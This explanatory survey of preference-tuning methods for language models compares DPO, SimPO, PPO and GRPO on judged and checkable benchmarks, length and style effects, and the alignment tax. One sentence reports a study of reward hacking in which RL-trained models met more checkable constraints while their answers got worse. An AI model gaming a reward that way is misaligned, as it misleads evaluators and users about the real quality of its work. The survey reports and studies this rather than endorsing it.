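Training on newly generated answers seems to help less when the feedback on them is poor. Ivison and colleagues added prompts about code and mathematics to the PPO training. With four different reward models, the coding score changed by +0.1, −3.0, +1.1 and −1.2 points. A learned reward model may not judge code accurately enough for extra coding prompts to help much, a problem that unit tests largely avoid.

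### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The clearest test of whether fresh data or the loss function matters more used mathematics. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on problems whose answers a program could check. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers before training, while in online DPO the latest model wrote new ones after every update, as in GRPO.

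| Training method | Math500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 |
| DPO, answers from a model refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 58.1 |

With fresh answers, DPO did as well as GRPO. The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the last three methods are indistinguishable, but all clearly beat offline DPO. Even refreshing the model every 100 updates was enough. The offline pairs also came from the model's own starting version, so fixed data is a problem even when the model itself wrote it, because the pairs become outdated as the model changes.

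*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) also found an advantage for online training, but only on some problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 58.0% with a version of GRPO, 54.4% with SFT and 49.1% with DPO. Li attributes much of this difference to answer format. On the harder MATH benchmark, all five methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. None of the modified DPO losses Li tested was significantly better than the original.

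Recent comparisons on code are less evenly matched. In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) used SFT, DPO and GRPO to train models to rewrite programs to run faster. GRPO raised pass@1 from 47% to 62%, while the gains from SFT and DPO soon levelled off. But GRPO received test results and running times for new programs, and its reward included correctness, while DPO used about 91,000 fixed examples ranked by efficiency. The GRPO model had also first been trained on 2,071 responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro. As in Xu and colleagues' experiment, the difference can't be attributed to the loss function alone.

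Other training methods can also collapse on fixed data. In *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning to 8,321 existing Python submissions, without preference pairs or new samples. Rewards were based on each submission's recorded test result, from 1 for passing to −1 for failing to compile. Scores on MBPP improved at first, but a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 0.5 billion parameters peaked after four passes over the data and solved no problems by the seventh. Models of other sizes and families collapsed similarly.

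A likely reason is that DPO keeps lowering the probability of the same failing programs. Its loss continues to fall as those probabilities approach zero, long after the model has stopped writing such programs. In online training such as PPO, programs that the model no longer writes disappear from the data, and any new kind of broken program receives a low reward as soon as it appears. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports a similar contrast for models that had to produce audio settings in a fixed format. Models trained with DPO often broke the format when $\beta$ was low, while those trained with GRPO followed it every time, even with no KL penalty.

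Fixed pairs can still be useful if training stops early enough. In an experiment on chat data, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that DPO had a higher win rate than GRPO while both models were close to the reference model. As training moved the DPO model further away, its win rate fell, even though it became better at telling chosen from rejected answers in held-out pairs.

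## How much does preference tuning raise instruction-following scores?

Preference tuning often raises the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a model with 7 to 9 billion parameters by 10 to 25 points, and sometimes by more. Scores on instructions that a program can check usually rise far less, and sometimes fall. Part of the judged gain comes from longer answers and from formatting that raises judges' scores, but some remains after statistical corrections for both.

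### Scores before and after tuning

Many of these experiments follow a setup from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which introduced the DPO variant of that name. Meng and colleagues started from either base models they had put through SFT or finished chat models. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset of about 61,000 pairs. For the chat models, they replaced the dataset's answers with the model's own and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reused this data. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tuned newer models on UltraFeedback prompts.

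Each cell shows the score before and after tuning. Lengths are average characters per AlpacaEval answer, which Yang and colleagues' main results leave out.

| Starting model and method | Study | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Length | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B after SFT, SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 8.4 → 21.5 | 6.2 → 20.8 | 914 → 1,868 | 1.3 → 16.6 |
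| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | Meng and colleagues | 26.0 → 40.3 | 25.3 → 37.9 | 1,920 → 1,883 | 22.3 → 32.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 26.0 → 44.7 | 25.3 → 40.5 | 1,920 → 1,825 | 22.3 → 33.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, SimPO | Meng and colleagues | 51.1 → 72.4 | 38.1 → 65.9 | 1,571 → 1,833 | 40.8 → 59.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO | Xiao and colleagues | 52.6 → 78.4 | 39.9 → 76.1 | 1,558 → 2,026 | 45.4 → 61.2 |
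| Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, PPO | Yang and colleagues | 17.3 → 40.5 | 10.0 → 45.3 | – | 18.5 → 40.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT, PPO | Yang and colleagues | 34.1 → 44.3 | 34.0 → 48.5 | – | 48.5 → 55.1 |

Meng and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. GPT-4 Turbo was also their baseline on AlpacaEval, but their Arena-Hard baseline was the older GPT-4 of March 2023. Xiao and colleagues used the same benchmarks. Yang and colleagues used a recent GPT-4o as the judge, with the May 2024 GPT-4o as the AlpacaEval baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as the Arena-Hard baseline.

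These gains are far larger than the sampling error, which was at most 1.4 points for the raw win rates in Meng and colleagues' main experiments. But gains can be much smaller. When Yang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary DPO on fixed preference pairs, its length-controlled win rate rose by only 2.8 points and its Arena-Hard score by 0.5.

### How SimPO changes the DPO loss

DPO scores an answer by how much its total log-probability has risen since before tuning. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

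$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in answer $y$, $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\gamma$ is a target margin by which the chosen answer should lead.

Dividing by length matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token has a log-probability of −0.5. The totals are −100 and −50. If the loss compared these totals, training would have to raise the chosen answer's total by 50 just to match the rejected answer's, and would do so by making long text more likely in general. Dividing by length gives both answers an average of −0.5, so they start out equal.

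Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for one of their Llama models. With these settings, the loss is $-\log\sigma(-1)$, or 1.31, when the chosen and rejected answers have the same average log-probability per token. The loss falls to 0.69, where DPO's loss starts, when the chosen answer's average is 0.5 higher. At that point, the chosen answer's tokens are typically about 1.65 times as likely as the rejected answer's.

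DPO already corrects for length to some extent, because the reference model also gives long answers lower total log-probabilities. Meng and colleagues found that the correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability after tuning was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. In the Mistral-7B experiment, removing the division cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. Answers grew from an average of 1,868 characters to 2,345 and included long, repetitive passages. Removing the target margin instead lowered the win rate less, to 16.8%.

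SimPO models still wrote longer answers than DPO models in three of the four main comparisons. Meng and colleagues argue that SimPO does little to raise its scores through longer answers, because its length-controlled win rates are higher than its raw ones. But a higher controlled win rate mostly reflects answers shorter than the baseline's, which average 2,049 characters. Mistral-7B's answers doubled in length and were still shorter than that. The tuned Mistral chat model's answers averaged 2,193 characters, and its controlled win rate (32.1%) was lower than its raw one (34.8%).

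### How much of the gain comes from length?

Early experiments with PPO suggested that longer answers could account for nearly all of the increase in reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama-7B models on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). They grouped answers from before and after tuning into 20-token ranges of length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the increase came from a shift towards longer answers.

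They then repeated PPO with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared both kinds of tuned model with the SFT model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after standard PPO (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
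| Win rate against SFT, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, only 2% of the reward gain came from answers scoring higher at the same length. A reward based only on length did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets.

Length alone doesn't explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers raised the average to 141 tokens but won only 48%. Training for length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to add description instead. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

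Length explains much less of the gain in some later experiments. After SimPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote answers that were 5% shorter, yet its raw win rate rose by 15 points. The raw win rate isn't corrected for length, so this result doesn't depend on the assumptions behind length control. One likely reason for the difference is that Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT model began with answers of about 100 tokens, whereas Llama-3-8B-Instruct already wrote nearly as much as the GPT-4 Turbo baseline.

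Xiao and colleagues removed length differences from the training data by cutting the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. After the cut, a reward model still preferred the same answer in 91% to 98.5% of pairs, depending on the data. With Mistral-7B, the change raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 12.9% to 24.7% and its raw win rate from 10.6% to 17.7%, although the model's answers became 11% shorter. Cutting both answers to half their original length, which left them unequal, raised the length-controlled win rate only to 17.2%. The length differences had apparently made training less effective.

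The same treatment gave mixed results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Length-controlled (%) | Raw (%) | Length | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.9 | 63.3 | 1,998 | 36.3 |
| DPO on equal-length pairs | 70.4 | 58.2 | 1,615 | 29.1 |

The controlled win rate went up while the other two scores went down. Xiao and colleagues attribute the fall in raw win rate to the judge's bias toward long answers. That may be right, but Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems, and a shorter answer may leave out something the user needs.

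### Better content or a more appealing style?

Style is harder to separate from content than length is, but Yang and colleagues report Arena-Hard scores with and without style control. PPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 22.3 points without style control and 13.7 with it. SimPO raised it by 19.3 points without and 11.4 with, so style control removed about 40% of each gain. DPO on fixed pairs produced a smaller gain that depended less on style, at 10.4 points without style control and 9.3 with it.

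The gain that remains after style control still reflects more than better content, because style control cannot adjust for tone, confidence or resemblance to the judge's own writing. Style control may also remove deserved credit, since a list can make a set of steps easier to follow.

One of Meng and colleagues' examples shows how closely the three sources of gain are mixed. An AlpacaEval prompt asks what language people in Argentina speak. GPT-4 Turbo answered in one paragraph, naming Spanish and its local variety, Rioplatense. The SimPO-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the same answer and added a numbered list of the dialect's features. Its answer is more detailed and better formatted, as Meng and colleagues say, but it also wrongly says that Argentines may pronounce "c" and "z" with a "sh" sound, which they actually use for "ll" and "y". A judge that doesn't notice the error will probably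 prefer this answer to GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Gains on checkable instructions

IFEval and IFBench use no judge, so good presentation does not raise their scores. Scores after each training stage are available for two families of open models. Pyatkin and colleagues list them for Tülu 3 8B, and *Olmo 3* lists them for its non-reasoning models. The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The Olmo AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

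| Model | Stage | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | SFT | 12.4 | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| | DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| | RL | 34.5 | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | SFT | 21.8 | 81.7 | 27.4 |
| | DPO | 43.3 | 82.0 | 29.3 |
| | RL | 40.9 | 85.6 | 32.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | SFT | 42.2 | 87.7 | 29.7 |
| | DPO | 69.7 | 87.3 | 36.3 |
| | RL | 59.8 | 88.8 | 39.7 |

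DPO raised the AlpacaEval scores of all three models by 21 to 28 points. On IFEval, it added 8.3 points for Tülu but made almost no difference for either Olmo model, even though about 42,000 of the 260,000 prompts in Olmo 3's DPO set came from collections for precise instruction following.

The 32-billion-parameter Olmo model started at 87.7% on IFEval, which left it less room to improve. All three models had plenty of room on IFBench, where they started at 30% or below, but gained only 2 to 7 points. The standard error of an IFBench score near 30% is about 2.6 points, so the smallest of these gains could easily be due to chance.

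For the versions of Olmo 3 that reason at length before answering, DPO lowered IFEval and IFBench scores by 1.4 to 2.6 points at both model sizes. For the smaller model, the RL stage then raised IFEval by 12 points and IFBench by 13.

Preference tuning can therefore help a model follow exact constraints, as it did for Tülu, but its main and most reliable effect is on how a judge rates the whole answer. Training on checkable rewards tends to improve constraint-following while lowering response quality. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compared three Olmo 3 models before and after the RL stage. All three satisfied more constraints afterwards, but their responses got worse.

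### Why small models score close to much larger ones

On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 44.7%, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 40.5% and Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct at 34.4%. The tuned Gemma-2-9B scored 72.4%, ahead of the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo at 55.0%. Few people would conclude from these scores that the two small models were more capable than the models they outscored.

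Ai2 researcher Nathan Lambert described a "chattiness paradox" in Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* (2024), in which preference tuning does improve models, but many developers push it so far that their benchmark scores become meaningless. In his view, no amount of preference tuning can make a 7-billion-parameter model really beat GPT-4. He expected good tuning to add a few points on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, and cited the scores of Snorkel AI's Mistral model as too good to be true.

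Lambert's explanation starts with the training data. In most public datasets, GPT-4 judged which answer was better, and it tends to favour long answers in its own style. The chosen answers therefore often come from OpenAI models or resemble their output, while many rejected ones come from weaker open models. Tuning makes the model more likely to produce text like the chosen answers. The KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a large model can change its style a lot while staying close to the reference model on the text where developers measure the difference.

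AlpacaEval's prompts also help small models, because many are simple enough for both models to answer correctly. The judge's choice then depends on presentation, which is what tuning changes most easily. Scores also depend on the source of the preference labels. When Meng and colleagues had a stronger reward model label Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers, SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. On Arena-Hard's harder prompts, the win rate rose only from 33.8% to 36.5%.

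Human votes are the best defence of these scores. Meng and colleagues developed the tuned Gemma model using only automated metrics, then submitted it to Chatbot Arena. It ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th. People who had no part in the training preferred the tuned model, so the judge's scores reflected something they valued. Lambert himself gives a similar example. Starling Beta, a chat model tuned with PPO, rose 10 places on Chatbot Arena even though its answers became longer. He also argues that style is valuable to readers.

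Human votes confirm the direction of the change but not its size. The Gemma model had the highest AlpacaEval score of the leading models that Meng and colleagues listed, but it ranked only 25th on Chatbot Arena. A high win rate shows that a judge prefers a model's answers on a particular set of mostly easy requests. Human voters may share some of the judge's stylistic preferences.

### Why published scores don't match

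The same method can get very different scores in different papers. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch Within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, retrained several earlier methods to compare them with their own variant of DPO, which ignores the reference model when it favours the rejected answer. They kept GPT-4 Turbo as the judge but generated answers with a newer version of vLLM, a program for running language models. Three papers now report results for DPO and SimPO on Mistral-7B after SFT:

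| Study | DPO, length-controlled (%) | SimPO, length-controlled (%) | DPO, Arena-Hard (%) | SimPO, Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 12.9 | 20.0 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 22.6 | 27.3 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

SimPO beats DPO on both benchmarks in Meng and colleagues' paper and in Yuan and colleagues' paper. However, Yuan and colleagues' DPO model has a higher AlpacaEval score than Meng and colleagues' SimPO model, so comparing those two scores would rank the methods in the wrong order. The newer software may not be the only cause of the mismatch, because Yuan and colleagues also ran their own search for training settings.

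The gap is even larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Meng and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both tuned it with DPO on the same pairs, and the tuned models' answers averaged nearly the same length (2,000 and 1,998 characters). Yet Meng and colleagues reported a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, while Xiao and colleagues reported 65.9%. Their scores for the untuned model differed by only 2.4 points, so subtracting the starting score would not make the two results agree.

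Scores from different papers also aren't comparable if the models were sampled at different temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and Meng and colleagues set it to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9 on AlpacaEval, depending on the model. For the Llama-3-8B base model, they tried five temperatures with DPO and used the chosen value for every method, which keeps their own comparison fair.

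Yang and colleagues changed both the judge and the baseline, so their 40.5% for Llama-3.1-8B is not directly comparable to scores in the other studies. The most reliable figures are differences between models that one team sampled and judged in the same way.

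## Do gains on one benchmark come with losses on others?

Preference tuning can raise a model's AlpacaEval score while lowering its scores in mathematics or programming. Such losses are common in small models tuned on general chat data, but the same data can lower one model's mathematics score and raise another's. Coding and instruction-following gains don't reliably go together. General preference data raise judged scores a lot but usually leave coding scores within a few points of where they were.

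### The alignment tax in InstructGPT

When preference tuning makes a model worse at other tasks, researchers call the loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues found one when they ran InstructGPT on standard language tests. Their labelers strongly preferred its answers to GPT-3's, but training with PPO had made the model worse at answering questions about a passage and at translating French. The researchers were concerned that a high tax would give developers a reason to use unaligned models that were more capable.

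The table shows the largest models' scores when each prompt includes a few worked examples. Each test has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| 175-billion-parameter model | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
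| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows their remedy, which was to continue some of the original pretraining during PPO. They added a term to the PPO objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

$x$ is now a piece of ordinary pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets the term's weight. The term rewards the model for still predicting such text well. It brought the SQuAD score back to GPT-3's level and reversed most of the drop in translation scores, with little effect on labelers' preferences.

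Without worked examples in the prompt, adding pretraining text to PPO recovered little of the loss on DROP. GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8, and the PPO model 13.1, or 15.2 with the pretraining text. Most of that loss had already appeared with SFT, so preference tuning was not the main cause. The pretraining text also reduced one of PPO's benefits. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, PPO raised the share of truthful and informative answers under the standard prompt from 25% to 75%, but only to 69% with the pretraining text.

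A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the reward fell substantially and the SQuAD and DROP scores still did not recover. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, few of which resembled the tests.

### An average that barely moved

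A model's average score can stay almost constant while its abilities change a lot. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, report six scores for Mistral-7B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Mistral-7B (%) | After SFT | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 40.7 | 30.4 | −10.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 59.8 | 57.4 | −2.4 |
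| Winograd (ambiguous references) | 77.6 | 77.4 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag | 82.3 | 83.6 | +1.3 |
| ARC (school science) | 58.2 | 61.2 | +3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 43.1 | 53.1 | +10.1 |
| Average | 60.3 | 60.5 | +0.2 |

After DPO, the model solved about 136 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Its gain on TruthfulQA almost cancels this loss in the average score, which makes it look as if DPO hardly affected the model. The average also weights a point of mathematics and a point of truthfulness equally, which few users would do. Meanwhile, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 8.4% to 15.1%.

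The trade-off is probably not a chance result of one evaluation. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a paper on another DPO variant, reports that GSM8K fell from 38.8% to 31.8%, with the same 10-point rise on TruthfulQA.

But Gao and colleagues found that other models improved in both mathematics and truthfulness. After DPO on UltraFeedback, GSM8K scores rose from 81.4% to 82.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 50.6% to 54.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 41.9% to 44.4% for Gemma-2-9B. TruthfulQA scores rose by 5 to 9 points for all three.

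None of these six tests involves code. *As Simple as Fine-tuning* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2024) included CRUX, which tests whether a model can work out what short Python functions do. The paper compared models tuned on their own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, with GPT-4o mini as the Arena-Hard judge.

| Model | Version | Arena-Hard (%) | GSM8K (%) | CRUX (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Before | 36.1 | 78.5 | 38.1 |
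| | DPO | 62.2 | 70.5 | 31.8 |
| | SimPO | 52.5 | 56.6 | 32.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Before | 54.5 | 87.9 | 44.6 |
| | DPO | 81.3 | 88.5 | 44.3 |
| | SimPO | 75.4 | 87.7 | 41.4 |

A large gain in judged answers can come with a large loss on other benchmarks or almost none. DPO raised the Arena-Hard scores of Llama and Gemma by about 26 points each. Llama lost 8 points on GSM8K and 6 on CRUX, while Gemma lost almost nothing. SimPO produced large AlpacaEval gains for both models, but Llama's GSM8K score fell by 22 points.

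### Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, stage by stage

Developers of complete models try to avoid such losses by mixing many kinds of training data. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) gives scores for each training stage at three model sizes. Each cell in the table lists three scores, measured after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled, and the two coding scores are pass@10.

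| Score (%) | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |

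Nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain came from DPO, which added 19 to 23 points at every size. DPO also raised IFEval and GSM8K scores, mostly for the smallest model. Reinforcement learning then added up to 1.3 points on IFEval and 3.3 on GSM8K.

Coding scores changed little. DPO lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's HumanEval+ score by 2.8 points, or about five problems, and raised the larger models' scores by about one or two problems. All these changes are within sampling error. The checkable rewards in the last stage covered mathematics and exact instructions but not code, and HumanEval+ scores changed by a point or less.

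Some of the small losses may reflect less varied answers. A model that writes ten similar programs is less likely to solve a problem within ten attempts (pass@10) than one that tries different approaches, even if each single attempt is equally likely to work. *LUMOS* (2026) found a pattern like this in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. On HumanEval, the SFT models and the models after reinforcement learning did about equally well with one attempt, but the SFT models pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew. With four attempts, the 32-billion-parameter SFT model scored 62.2% on HumanEval and 44.0% on MBPP, compared with 61.6% and 41.0% after reinforcement learning. OLMo 2 also went through DPO between these two stages, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

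In *Olmo 3*, the last training stage, reinforcement learning, undid part of the gain from DPO on AlpacaEval, which is scored by an automated judge. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter instruct models lost 2.4 and 9.9 points on AlpacaEval, while their IFEval scores rose. Tülu 3 shows no such fall, so reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't always lower judged scores.

Coding improved more clearly when the reward came from running code. In *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), training Olmo 3's SFT model on about 12,000 programming problems with GRPO raised its LiveCodeBench score from 9.5% to 13.8%, and a modified method reached 15.2%. This training used no preference pairs, and most of the convincing gains in the earlier experiments on code-only tuning also relied on test results.

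One of Lambert and colleagues' comparison models shows a larger trade-off. Nvidia's Nemotron, a version of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with further preference tuning, scored 66.1% on AlpacaEval, compared with 33.4% for the original Llama model. But it scored 8 points lower on IFEval, 9 points lower on GSM8K and 4 points lower (about seven problems) on HumanEval+. It scored half a point higher on the original HumanEval, so the coding loss appeared only under HumanEval+'s stricter tests.

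### Was there too little code and mathematics in the data?

Tuning might let a model's coding and arithmetic abilities decay if the preference data contain few programs or calculations. Lambert and colleagues' prompt counts allow a rough check of how common such examples are. The counts cover the mixes for both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, so the shares for either model may differ.

| Type of prompt | Share of SFT prompts | Share of DPO prompts | Change in the 8-billion model's score during DPO |
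|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | 3% | 20% | IFEval +8.3 |
| Mathematics | 36% | 8% | GSM8K +8.1 |
| Code | 15% | 3% | HumanEval+ −2.8 |

The ability with the largest share of the DPO prompts gained the most, and the one with the smallest share lost a little. Mathematics also gained, although its share had fallen by more than three quarters. A modest amount of relevant data may be enough for a gain, and 3% may be too little, but three abilities in one recipe are too few to establish a threshold.

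Gao and colleagues' experiments show that a lack of mathematics questions in the training data can lower scores, but doesn't explain the whole drop. Their method, Selective DPO, trains only on preference pairs that are easy for the model. To find these, they trained several models on random halves of the data and measured each model's DPO loss on the pairs it had not seen. They kept the half of the pairs with the lowest loss, which removed many mathematics questions.

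With Mistral-7B, the selection raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval to 27.1%, compared with 15.1% for ordinary DPO, but GSM8K fell to 14.5%. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised GSM8K to 28.6% and the six-test average from 58.4% to 62.1%. That GSM8K score is about the same as with ordinary DPO, and still 12 points below the SFT model's. Since UltraFeedback raised the GSM8K scores of three other models, its contents alone can't explain why Mistral's fell.

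### Lost ability or a changed format?

A model can also lose points by giving correct answers in a format the scoring program doesn't recognize. The GSM8K program looks for the final number after a row of hash signs. Gao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B after Selective DPO often reached the right number but gave it in a conversational sentence, which the program marked as wrong. They don't report how often this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown.

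Two evaluations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct suggest that it can be large. Both groups tested models tuned on the same preference data. Liu and colleagues put five solved problems in the prompt, which showed the model how to lay out an answer, while Mao and colleagues gave no examples.

| GSM8K (%) | Before | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 75.7 | 75.4 | 70.7 |
| No examples | 78.5 | 70.5 | 56.6 |

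With solved examples in the prompt, the loss from DPO vanished and the loss from SimPO shrank from 22 points to 5, so the models had evidently kept most of their arithmetic ability. The format of the final answer may not account for the whole difference, because examples can also help in other ways, such as by prompting a model to work step by step. But Mistral-7B still lost 10 points in Gao and colleagues' test with five solved problems in the prompt.

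Lambert and colleagues also attribute many of the lowest scores in their comparisons to formatting failures and repetitive text. Magpie, an 8-billion-parameter model, had the highest AlpacaEval score in its size group, 49.0%, but scored only 5.1% on a harder mathematics benchmark and 38.8% on IFEval. A person reading Magpie's answers might notice less of a problem than these scores suggest, but software that has to extract a number from them would fail as the scoring program did.

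### Training too far

The model may also over-fit, adapting so closely to the preference data that it gets worse at other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues saw signs of this when they doubled the length of PPO training for their 1.3-billion-parameter model. Its SQuAD and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below, even with pretraining text mixed in. Stopping earlier would have avoided that loss. But the DPO runs on UltraFeedback typically made only one pass over the data, so cutting repeated passes can't improve them.

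Mao and colleagues argue that the problem comes from how the loss pushes down rejected answers. For an answer that consists of one token with probability $\pi$, training to raise or lower its log-probability produces a gradient on the model's raw score for the token that is proportional to $1-\pi$. This gradient shrinks as training raises the probability, which slows the rise, and grows as training lowers it, which speeds up the fall.

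DPO multiplies the gradient for each pair of answers by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which shrinks as the gap between the two answers widens. This does little to limit training when the answers are nearly identical, as they often are in mathematics and code. Suppose two solutions differ in one token, and the reference model gave both versions the same probability. After some training, the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1\times\log(0.8/0.05) = 0.28$, and $\sigma(-0.28)$ is 0.43. That is still 86% of its starting value of 0.5, although the model already strongly prefers the correct token.

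The paper's alternative, bidirectional negative feedback (BNF), weakens the push in both directions. If training has halved a rejected token's probability, the push on it is also halved. The next table compares BNF with DPO and four other methods. SLiC-HF and ORPO both include an SFT loss on the chosen answers, which counters the fall in their probability. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the two answers, and KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs.

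| Score (%) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | CRUX | Mistral-7B-Instruct: Arena-Hard | GSM8K | CRUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 36.1 | 78.5 | 38.1 | 18.9 | 42.7 | 25.1 |
| DPO | 62.2 | 70.5 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 42.2 | 22.3 |
| SLiC-HF | 46.3 | 66.6 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 43.6 | 24.3 |
| ORPO | 49.2 | 74.8 | 34.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 | 23.6 |
| BNF | 52.1 | 77.0 | 35.4 | 34.5 | 39.7 | 24.3 |
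| IPO | 51.3 | 79.9 | 39.2 | 26.1 | 35.8 | 28.3 |
| KTO | 45.8 | 78.8 | 38.9 | 27.7 | 42.6 | 23.3 |

Adding an SFT loss doesn't reliably preserve mathematics performance. SLiC-HF preserved it in Mistral but left Llama with a lower GSM8K score than DPO did, and ORPO showed the opposite pattern. Both methods also differ from DPO in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT loss.

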